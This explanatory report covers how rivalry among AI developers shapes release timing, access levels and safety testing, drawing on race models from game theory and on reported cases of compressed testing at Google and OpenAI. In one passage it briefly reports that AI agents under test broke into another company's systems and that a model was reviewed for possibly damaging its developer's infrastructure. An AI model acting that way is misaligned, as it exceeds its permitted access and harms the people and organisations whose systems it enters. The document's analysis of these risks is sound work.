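# How competition affects when AI models are released and how openly

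## What does a developer decide when it releases a model?

Companies that train large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and their Chinese rivals Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, compete for customers, staff and investment. They mostly decide for themselves when to release each new model and in what form. A company that sees a competitor about to launch might shorten its testing, give away a model it had meant to sell, or stop publishing research that the competitor could use. It might also carry on as planned. These decisions matter outside the industry because a hurried release can put a badly tested model in front of millions of people, and because some releases cannot be undone.

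A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that the developer produces through training. Anyone who has the file can run the model and alter it, while someone who just has an account on the developer's website can only send requests and get answers back.

### Four decisions in one word

"Release" sounds like a single event, but it covers at least four decisions:

- when the model becomes available;
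- who may use it;
- which safeguards have to be in place first;
- what the developer publishes, whether weights, training methods or the results of safety tests.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a useful example because the company explained all four decisions within a few days. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, reported that the company had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections. OpenAI planned to make Astra widely available but to limit advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first. It had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step, so its own policy required stronger safeguards. It promised to publish test results at launch and did not release the weights. OpenAI launched Astra two days later, along with its *Safety overview* (2026).

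Pressure from a rival can change one of these decisions without changing the others. A company might keep its launch date but weaken the safeguards, or keep the safeguards but give fewer people access. The claim that competition made a company rush a release and the claim that it made the company release a model more openly therefore need separate evidence.

### From internal use to open source

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) is the usual source for classifying the options. Its author, Irene Solaiman of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, looked at systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 and set out six levels of access. A fully closed system is unavailable to anyone outside the developer, or even outside one team. In a staged release, the developer widens access step by step. Hosted access lets people use the model through the developer's own site,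 and access through an API (a programming interface) lets their software call it. The last two levels are downloadable models and fully open ones, which are the most accessible. A developer can also select who gets hosted, API or downloadable access, which is called gating.

Five steps are enough for most purposes, each with a 2025 or 2026 model as its example.

| Step | Level on Solaiman's gradient | What outsiders get | Example |
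|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Fully closed | Nothing, perhaps not even news that the model exists | Claude Mythos Preview, 24 February to 7 April 2026 |
| Restricted release | Gated access | Use of the model, for approved organisations | Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Paid interface | Hosted and API access | Answers to requests, with the developer's safeguards in between | Claude Fable 5.2 |
| Open weights | Downloadable | The weights, under a licence | Kimi K3 |
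| Full open source | Fully open | Weights, training data and code | Olmo 3 |

Internal use is easy to overlook because outsiders don't see it happen. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines internal deployment as the use of AI systems inside the companies that develop them, and treats it as a source of risk in its own right. Anthropic and OpenAI have come to agree. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review, the company's first of that kind, before staff could use an early version widely. The concern was that the model could damage Anthropic's own infrastructure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also places risk in the development and testing of models inside the company. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), legal duties apply mainly once a system goes to outside users,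 and governments see little of what happens earlier. Existing laws may allow a broader reading. *AI Behind Closed Doors* reviewed over 20 legal texts and found that in most of them "deploy" could cover more than a public or commercial release.

Anthropic staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. A model's launch date therefore doesn't show when it was ready. A developer that already has a finished model can respond to a rival's launch within days without having rushed training.

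In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the current arrangement, in which organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2, while Fable 5.2 is on general sale. The two are the same underlying model, but Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page explains that many of general users' queries about biology or cybersecurity go to a weaker model instead. The gradient therefore classifies offers rather than models, since the same weights can be offered at two points on it at the same time.

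The distinction between open weights and open source causes more confusion. Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download it. But its licence requires services that sell access to the model to make a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million, as Nathan Lambert explained in *Open Language Models* (2026), a lecture at Harvard. Lambert does not count licences with such conditions as open source. Whether a model is open source also depends on what the developer releases with the weights. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* requires the code and the "data information" used to derive the weights, but not the whole dataset. Yann Dietrich, in a comment that InfoQ (2024) carried, described the standard as enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Lambert's usage is stricter and includes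 the training data, as does Solaiman's "fully open".

Few well-known releases meet even the looser standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the information about data that the definition asks for. Olmo 3, which the research institute Ai2 published in November 2025, does come with weights, data and code. (Lambert helped to build the Olmo family, so he is not a neutral judge of its merits, but what it includes is not in dispute.)

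People who are allowed to download a model may still be unable to use it. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes release from access, which also depends on resources, usability and whether the model is useful for the task. A large model needs hardware that most people do not own. In Mozilla's survey of developers, open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones, which Mozilla attributes to tooling rather than capability.

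### Safety frameworks and system cards

A safety framework is a developer's published policy that sets out which protections a model must have before release, depending on its dangerous capabilities. METR, which evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with such a framework and compared the policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve described safeguards for deployment. Nine set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A slightly different nine gave conditions for stopping a deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

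OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area of risk. The company will not deploy a model that reaches High until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At Critical, the level Astra reached in cybersecurity, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject them, and a board committee oversees the result. The leaders who make these decisions also have to worry about rivals' launches.

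California has given these policies some legal force. Its Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that developers must publish transparency reports. Developers still choose their own thresholds. All twelve companies in METR's comparison reserved the right to revise their policies, and some frameworks let a developer consider marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what rivals' models already make possible.

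A developer can be stricter than its framework requires. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general sale because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, and noted that its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had not required this. Competition can probably weaken this kind of voluntary restraint most easily, since a company can give it up without breaking any written promise.

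In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says that it publishes a system card with each release, a document covering the model's capabilities, its safeguards and the decision to deploy it. Anthropic's periodic risk reports cover all of its models together. The card for Mythos Preview runs to more than 240 pages and was the company's first for a model that it had not put on general sale. A developer can also sell a model while withholding details about it. When Anthropic put Fable 5 on sale, it released another long card but, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, left out the model's size, architecture, training data and methods.

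Readers can reasonably question how far to trust a system card. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 itself, with some outside evaluators. But it also reported in the card that it now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", which one would not expect if the card were pure advertising. The dates and stated reasons are the most useful parts for studying release decisions.

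### Why a developer cannot take weights back

A developer that sells access through an interface keeps the model on machines it controls or on those of an authorised host. It can therefore close accounts, limit the number of requests, tighten filters or switch the model off. Claude Fable 5 is one example. Gangwar (2026) reports in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Fable and Mythos models went offline in 2026 because of government directives. Anthropic's product page lists the interruption, the return of access, and a later change that made the biology safeguards block fewer harmless questions. An older example is Meta's language model Galactica. Solaiman records that Meta withdrew the public demo within three days, after people pointed out that it could generate disinformation.

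A developer cannot rely on any of those controls once people download the model. The copy runs on someone else's computer, so the developer cannot cut off access or read logs of its use. Filters either stay on the developer's servers or come with the download as code that the user can delete. The downloaded model is still trained to refuse certain requests, but anyone who has the weights can weaken those refusals with further training. The developer can still set licence terms, but Solaiman points out that it can hardly enforce them when it cannot see how people use the model, and Lambert notes that much of what these licences contain is untested in court.

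Even closed weights can leak. Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version opened. Eleven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison accordingly include protection of the weights in their frameworks. Nor can a developer recall what people have already taken from an interface by switching it off, including answers that a competitor may have used to train its own model (a practice known as distillation). But a developer that starts with an interface can still decide to publish the weights later, and only then does it lose the option of restricting access to that model.

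### A ratchet can turn either way

A ratchet is a process in which each competitor's step makes the next step in the same direction easier and a return harder. Both effects are required, so companies that copy one another but could stop at any time without losing anything are not in a ratchet.

If one company publishes the weights of a strong model, its rivals find it harder to charge for something similar. One of them may then publish too, perhaps reasoning that its own release adds little danger. Neither company can withdraw its weights once they are public. If this happens several times, the freely available models get steadily stronger, even if every company would have preferred to wait.

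Secrecy can spread by the same logic. If one company stops describing its training methods, rivals that keep publishing theirs give away knowledge and receive less in return, so they stop too. The first to resume would then help its competitors and get nothing back. Published weights can't be recalled, but a company can end its secrecy whenever it chooses, and only the commercial disadvantage discourages it. A company can also withhold the weights of its next model, so each release is permanent but the policy of releasing weights is not. Both trends could even happen at once, with companies publishing more weights and fewer methods.

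It is harder to tell whether competition is actually making releases more closed or more open. Solaiman found that closed and limited releases of language models became more common after 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and that the more powerful models from large companies tended to be closed. Solaiman offered more than one possible explanation, including that powerful models may need more careful handling and that more large companies had become able to build them. In 2023, Solaiman called it "unclear" whether openness elsewhere would push closed companies to open up. Mozilla reported that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, which at least shows that a company can reverse direction.

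### What would show that competition caused a decision

Showing that competition caused a particular decision requires identifying a move by a rival, a change in the developer's plans, and evidence linking the two. Trends and launch dates are not enough on their own.

The rival's move can be a launch or a credible rumour of one, provided the developer knew about it before deciding. The changed plan is often harder to establish, because outsiders rarely know what the original plan was. For example, Axios observed in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic first limited its Mythos models to a handful of organisations, then began selling a public version less than three months later. Anthropic had written in April that it was developing safeguards for a next generation of general-access models, so the June launch may have been the plan all along, even though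 it looks like a retreat under pressure.

The evidence on Astra has the opposite gap, because it shows that the plan changed but not that a competitor caused the change. OpenAI said it had delayed the release because of the model's cyber capabilities and an incident in which AI agents under test broke into another company's systems. It did not mention a rival. Better evidence of a competitor's influence would be messages or minutes from the time, testimony from people involved in the decision, or a formal decision that cites the competitor's model. A company's public explanation is weaker evidence, because the company has an incentive to attribute a delay to caution and an early launch to the model being ready.

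## Why would a rival's progress lead a developer to release sooner?

The standard explanation comes from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two developers have similar models that are nearly ready, and each can release early or wait until its safety work is finished. If both wait, each gets 3 units of profit. If only one releases early, it wins most of the customers and gets 4, while the other gets 1. If both release early, they split the market with worse products and get 2 each.

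| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A releases early** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Developer A does better by releasing early whatever B does. If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing early and 3 by waiting. If B releases early, A gets 2 by releasing early and 1 by waiting. B faces the same payoffs, so both release early and get 2 each, though each would have got 3 if both had waited. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can arise even if neither developer is reckless or misjudges the risk.

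A penalty for releasing early would change the outcome if it were greater than the margin of 1. Suppose the penalty is 1.5, perhaps from a fine or lost customers. Releasing early then gives A 2.5 if B waits and 0.5 if B also releases early, so A does better by waiting in either case. With a penalty below 1, both developers would still release early.

Repetition can also encourage developers to wait. If each developer waits only until the other releases early, a developer that releases early gains 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. Waiting is then at least as good as releasing early if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before.

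The LessWrong essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes that AI developers face payoffs like these. Releasing alone might be worth 2.5 instead of 4, for example, because the developer would take all the blame if something went wrong. A would then prefer to wait if B waited and to release if B released, so it would wait whenever it thought B more than two-thirds likely to wait. Trust therefore matters in this version, though it makes no difference in the original game. Public statements don't settle which version is right. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. A player in a prisoner's dilemma would give the same answer, since 3 is better than 2, but would then be tempted to release anyway.

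### How much safety will a team give up?

Real developers can cut a little testing or a lot. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled this as a sliding scale in a race to build the first powerful AI. Their model has five variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners.
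- s is a team's level of safety precautions, from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety).
- e is enmity, from 0 to 1, or how much a team minds another team's success.

The team with the highest c − s wins, where c is its capability and s is its level of caution, so each extra unit of caution reduces its progress by one unit. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, while a disaster is worth 0 to every team.

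Take first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team now lowers its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/µ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

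s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, they take full precautions and s is 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose s = 1/2 and the risk of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 1/5 and the risk is 80%. The risk is higher with five teams because a team in a crowded race seldom wins, so it seldom suffers the consequences of its own carelessness, but it gains as much as before by skimping on safety. Halving the enmity removes the risk for two teams and reduces it to 60% for five. These percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured µ or e for real companies.

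The model's most surprising result is that information about capability can increase the risk. With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 2, the risk is zero if the teams know neither team's capability, 33% if each knows its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that learns it is weak can only compensate by cutting precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's caution depends on the size of its lead, and in this example a leader that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.1. If the model is right, a benchmark score showing that a competitor is close behind would make a developer less careful.

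Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can speed up or slow down at any moment and react to each other. If a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys an AI model, the firm can build a lead before its rival notices, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks, which is a real example of such a lag.

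The disagreement comes mostly from timing. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses only once, so it can learn that a rival is a threat but can't respond to a rival's good behaviour. The type of information also matters. A developer that learns a rival is close has a reason to hurry, while one that can verify the rival has slowed down has a reason to slow down too. In *Racing to Ruin*, though, faster detection can at first make things worse when firms only partly trust each other, because each would rather see proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

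### More firms and a shared disaster

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model the trade-off in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work, and each divides scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of being first, while safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays the result. An article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, lists two starting assumptions: firms see enormous value in reaching AGI first, and AGI could be catastrophic if firms develop or deploy it unsafely.

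The main finding is that "the more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," as Dziuda told the Harris School. If the industry's total resources stay fixed but more firms share them, the firms spend a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but in a market with few firms it can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because the firms have enough to spend on both speed and safety.

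The model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. As a made-up example, suppose AGI is worth 10 to the winner, a disaster is worth −20 to every firm, and the chance of disaster is 40%. A firm with no rivals expects 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 and doesn't build. If a rival is going to build at the same level of risk anyway, staying out is worth −8 and joining with an even chance of winning is worth −5, so the firm joins.

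*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies a stronger form of this reasoning to deployment. If every player faces the same risk of catastrophe whether it deploys early or waits, the risk doesn't affect its decision. Players then deploy as early as they would if there were no risk, however large the risk is.

This only works if one firm's restraint does nothing to reduce the risk. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* drops that assumption. Its hazard depends on how far the most advanced firm is ahead of a safety threshold, so a leader that pauses lowers its own risk. The threshold advances at a steady speed g, and the firms' top speed is 1. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which summarizes the disaster rate that racing firms face. If it is below (1 − g)(α − β),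 the firms race and lasting restraint from a level start is impossible. If it is above (1 − g)α, mutual restraint can last and a permanent race cannot. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, those limits are 0.5 and 1.

Between the limits, either outcome is possible, and which one occurs depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, a leader facing a rival that will race regardless gets 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down for a while and 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race, even though both firms would do better if both held back.

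So developers may not be careful even with a frightening technology. Their caution depends partly on whether they believe that delaying their own release would make anyone safer, and a company that expects three others to launch something similar within weeks has an obvious reason to doubt it.

### Choosing a release date

All of these models except the one in *Strategic Preemption* are mainly about who develops a technology first or how quickly, and a developer could win that kind of race without releasing anything. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026), a preprint marked "preliminary and incomplete", models the release date itself.

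Two firms start work at the same time, and each decides only when to release. More time makes the model better and less harmful, with diminishing returns, but later profits count for less. The first firm to release gets more than half of the market. Each firm wants to wait for a better product, but also wants to release just before the other. A firm won't release first until doing so, with the larger market share, is worth as much as releasing second at the best later time, with the smaller share.

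In Qi's worked example, the first firm gets 70% of the market. The best release date for society, counting the harm from an immature model, is time 2.64. A firm without rivals would release at 2.40, and a firm with a competitor would release at 0.38. By the example's quality formula, the model reaches about 32% of its maximum quality by 0.38, 91% by 2.40 and 93% by 2.64. Most of the hurry therefore comes from the rival, and only a little from the firm's disregard for harm to others. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly splits the pressure to race into impatience, the hazard that firms impose on one another, and the contest itself. An early release is therefore not enough to show that competition caused it, since an impatient company would release too soon even without competitors.

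Qi's model, however, does not support the conclusion that both firms release at 0.38. If they did, each would get half the market, worth about 0.15 at that point, while a firm that let the other go first and released at 2.40 would get about 0.21. One firm should therefore wait, so the model as written gives a reason for one very early release followed by a much later one. It does not explain the cluster of launches in November 2025 that Qi treats as confirmation.

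The size of the effect also depends heavily on the assumption that the first firm gets 70%. If it gets 55%, the same equation puts the early release at about 1.05 rather than 0.38, and if being first brings no advantage, the distortion disappears. By contrast, Qi finds that each extra competitor brings the release date forward, though by less each time.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) takes into account that a release shows everyone whether the technology is safe, which Qi leaves out. In its two-period model, a firm can deploy in the first period, or spend that period on private testing and decide in the second. A firm whose AI model proves unsafe withdraws it and pays for part of the harm.

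Their payoffs can reproduce the opening game. Suppose there is a 20% chance that both firms' models are unsafe and an 80% chance that both are safe, and that testing always reveals which. A safe model earns 1 per period in total, an unsafe release costs 4.2 in liability, and a firm that enters first keeps 70% of the market. If both firms test first, each expects 0.40. If only one deploys early, it expects 0.52 and the other expects 0.24. If both deploy early, each expects 0.38. Each firm does better by deploying early whatever the other does, so both deploy early, even though testing would have revealed whether their models were safe.

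If testing is less reliable, competition can instead lead firms to deploy too late. When two firms use similar technology, each may wait for the other to launch first so it can learn from its rival's mistakes, even where they would earn more in total by both deploying at once. Choi and colleagues find that as the probability of an unsafe model rises, the typical distortion changes from deploying too early to deploying too late. When the risk is very high, no firm deploys in the first period, with or without competition. A rival's progress can therefore be a reason to wait, a possibility that the simpler games rule out by assumption.

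### When competition rewards caution

Rivalry does not produce a race to the bottom in every industry. Drug companies benefit from reaching the market first but still run long trials. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, thought this was most likely because companies in established industries have to pay for more of the harm they cause than AI companies do.

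They describe several ways this happens. Buyers who can observe safety will pay less for a dangerous product or avoid it. A company that sells one loses its reputation, which is expensive if it hopes to keep selling for years. Courts can make it pay damages, and regulators can fine it or restrict the whole industry. In the opening game, all of these lower the 4 that a developer gets by releasing early alone. Some also raise the 1 that a patient developer gets, because customers who value safety stay with it or come back.

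However, each of these incentives has to be strong enough to outweigh the benefit of releasing early. If a developer expects a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing 10 units, the expected penalty is 0.5 units, and the developer still does better by releasing early. The probability would have to exceed 10% to change that.

Askell and colleagues doubted that the incentives were strong enough in AI. Customers cannot easily tell how safe a complex model is, and developers may misjudge it themselves. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, so it does not reduce sales. A very large disaster could cost more than the company can pay, which limits how much liability can deter it. Qi's example suggests that even full payment might not be enough. A charge equal to the full social harm moves the early release from 0.38 to 0.78, still far short of 2.64, because the advantage of going first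 remains.

Some of this has changed since 2019, because system cards and California's disclosure rules give buyers more information. Competition probably rewards some kinds of safety much more than others. A business will quickly notice if a coding agent deletes its files, and may switch to another supplier, but it has little reason to notice or care how much the same model would help somebody planning a biological attack.

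Askell and colleagues also assumed that companies are driven solely by profit, though they didn't find this plausible. They considered it close to a worst case, since staff and founders who care about the public will usually favour more caution. That seems fair for most motives, but a developer convinced that its rivals are less responsible could see getting ahead of them as a public service.

### Where the assumptions fit AI releases badly

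*Racing to the Precipice* models a contest that ends when one team wins a single prize, which is its most obvious mismatch with the AI industry. AI companies sell competing models at the same time and replace them every few months; Anthropic went from Claude Fable 5 to 5.2 within 2026. A company that comes second at one launch can come first at the next. Askell and colleagues therefore suggested that AI development may be a perpetual race to stay ahead. Such a race makes any one launch less valuable and gives developers repeated chances to reciprocate each other's restraint, but the pressure never ends if the leaders stay close together.

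A single prize would be more realistic if a lead could grow until nobody could catch up. Choi and colleagues describe one way this might happen, in which a laboratory with better models uses them to build the next generation faster. But the laboratory can do this without releasing the models, so it has good reason to develop quickly but little reason to launch early, except that sales may pay for the next round of training.

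Releasing a model does give a developer customers and data about how people use it, and can make it harder for users to switch to a rival. Nobody has a reliable figure for the combined size of these advantages. Askell and colleagues point to research on other industries in which late entrants often did better, partly because they could copy the pioneer's work and learn from its errors. In AI, a late entrant may also be able to train on the pioneer's outputs. Qi's predicted release date depends heavily on the first firm's market share, so measuring the advantages of releasing would do the most to show whether the pressure the theory describes is strong or weak.

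Qi's preprint assumes that a better model is always less harmful and that a perfect model does no harm, which is harder to defend. The assumption is reasonable for mistakes and unreliability but wrong for dangerous capabilities, where the improvement itself creates the danger. Spending extra months making Mythos Preview better at hacking would not have made it safer to release, but spending them on safeguards might have.

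Most of the models also leave out the choice of who gets access. Qi considers staged release in an extension, where a stronger first-mover advantage shortens the period of limited access. Competition could therefore have an effect that launch dates alone would not show.

Finally, Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe model and so limit the damage to one period. That assumption fails for open weights, because the developer cannot recall them. The first firm to release bears the risk of finding out whether its model is safe, and only rivals that haven't yet released anything can still use the result.

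## When has a rival's launch brought a release forward or shortened testing?

Theory suggests that a rival's progress will usually lead a developer to release sooner and occasionally to wait. This is hard to check against real launches because most of the people who know why a company chose a date work for that company. Journalists have still reconstructed a handful of cases since 2022 in which a rival seems to have changed a developer's timetable. The evidence is strong if someone who made the decision has given the rival as the reason, moderate if it comes from documents or several insiders, and weak if it is only that two launches were close together. Evidence from a single case can also be stronger for one claim than for another, since insiders may know that testing was short without knowing why.

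### Why close launch dates prove little

News coverage often treats two launches in the same week as a duel. But suppose that other developers release 40 notable models a year, on dates spread at random, and that a company then launches a model of its own. Seven dates lie within three days of that launch: the day itself, the three before and the three after. Any one of the 40 other releases misses all seven with probability 358/365, so the chance that at least one of them falls there is

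1 − (358/365)^40 ≈ 0.54

More than half of all launches would therefore fall close to another one even if developers ignored each other. The figure of 40 other releases is an assumption, and a real count would depend on which models one considers notable. With 20 other releases the chance is 32%, and with 80 it is 79%.

Companies probably also favour the same conference seasons and avoid the same holidays, which produces more coincidences. A shorter gap between launches is somewhat better evidence that one prompted the other. The chance that one of 40 releases in a year falls on the day after a given launch is about 10%. But a developer with ten launches a year would still expect one such case by luck, and people would remember that launch rather than the other nine.

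### Google's Bard, 2022–23

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to Communications Today's *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a reprint of a New York Times article. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which made chatbots popular, opened to the public on 30 November 2022. By December, Google's leaders had declared a "code red", an internal emergency that puts one priority above the rest, and had become willing to take more risk. That account comes from Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a reprint of a Bloomberg investigation that drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers.

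Google scored its products for readiness in several categories. Jen Gennai, who led the group that checked them against the company's AI principles, told her team that some compromises might be necessary to release products faster. Child safety would still have to reach 100%, but 80 or 85% might be enough for "fairness", Google's term for reducing bias. The New York Times also reviewed a recording in which Gennai described how Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had told research and safety executives to fast-track AI projects. Walker had told them that Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, was pushing hard for a release. Some of the executives replied that they would maintain their safety standards.

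In March 2023 two of Gennai's reviewers recommended that Google block the launch of its new chatbot, Bard. People familiar with the process said Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this, saying that reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment went ahead, that she had added risks to their document, and that a group of senior leaders then approved a limited launch. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

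This is the best-documented case of a rival's launch loosening a developer's standards, because the recording and Gennai's remarks about scores date from the months when Google was deciding. It is less clear how much earlier Bard came out as a result. Pichai said at a conference in 2025 that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot "maybe a few months down the line", as Goldman (2025) reports in *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*. He may have meant a few months after Bard's launch, but if he meant a few months after ChatGPT's, that is roughly when Bard came out anyway. Pichai added that the chatbot still had a lot of issues, which confirms that Google thought it wasn't ready when ChatGPT came out.

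ChatGPT also affected how Google released Bard. The company called Bard an experiment, limited who could use it and attached disclaimers. Employees said Google's leaders hoped the public would forgive an experiment's faults. Some staff believed Google had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than competing chatbots.

Google was hurrying to release Bard when the chatbot made a factual error during a presentation in February. The company then lost $100 billion in market value, Fortune (2023) reported. In the simple game between two developers, that loss would count as a penalty for moving early, though investors may have been reacting to a weak product rather than a rushed one. Google still launched Bard six weeks later.

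The chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine, also in February 2023, is a poorer example than it first seems. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner and investor, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had been pushing every product team to adopt AI since the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT came out. The most striking evidence of haste is an email that Sam Schillace, a Microsoft executive, sent in March, after the Bing chatbot was already out. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. He argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long term, and that the difference is sometimes a matter of weeks. The email is good evidence that at least one executive believed in a large first-mover advantage, which the economic models depend on, but it doesn't establish why Microsoft launched in February.

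### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI*, report that OpenAI chose the date because it knew Google was about to preview a model with similar abilities and wanted to draw attention away from it. Their sources were current and former employees and others familiar with the company. The safety teams asked Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, for more time. She had sometimes delayed earlier launches at their request but said this date could not change. According to one source, the teams had nine days for their assessments and worked more than 20 hours a day.

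The Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that the testing took a single week. Three people told the Post that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry, and that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. A representative of the company's preparedness team, which tests for catastrophic risks, agreed that the timing had been "squeezed" and said that this was not the best way to do it, but that a week was enough to complete the tests.

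OpenAI had made some preparations for the tight schedule. The team rehearsed the tests a few weeks ahead and arranged for human evaluators in several cities to be ready as soon as the model was. It warned the Safety Advisory Group to expect little time for analysis. Company leaders had also agreed in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This made a rushed evaluation less dangerous, but it also meant that bad results would have changed the version OpenAI launched without delaying the launch.

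There is little doubt that OpenAI compressed the testing. The evidence that Google influenced the decision is only moderate and comes from several anonymous insiders. OpenAI denies that influence and says that only its own safety and readiness processes determine its release dates. The release date slightly supports the insiders' account, because companies announce their conferences in advance and OpenAI could easily have planned around Google's.

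OpenAI had not finished or verified all of the tests by the day it launched GPT-4o, although the safety team's preliminary view was that the model was safe. One source told Kahn and colleagues that a researcher later found signs that the model posed a "high" risk for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour. OpenAI had promised not to release a model with a high rating. The company replied that the later tests had a methodological flaw and that its original rating of "medium" was right. Outsiders can't settle this without the test data. Eleven months after the launch, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks covered by its Preparedness Framework.

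The same reporting describes a hurried release of o1, a reasoning model, in September 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly wanted to release it almost as soon as it had finished training, largely to convince investors in a new funding round that the company was still ahead of its competitors. Some staff thought the model was neither reliable nor safe enough. Two members of the board's safety committee, Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, said the release showed rigorous testing and safeguards. Nobody in this account pointed to a particular launch by a rival. If the account is right, competition can also hurry a release through investors' expectations.

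### The reports of shorter testing in 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that testers had only days to evaluate OpenAI's o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's eight sources were OpenAI staff and outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester who thought OpenAI should be getting more cautious, not less.

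The complaints were about the type of testing as well as the time. Testers may fine-tune a model, or train it further on specialised material, to find out how much it could help somebody build a biological weapon. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. OpenAI also tested checkpoints, versions saved before training is complete, and a former technical employee called that bad practice. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the models it released.

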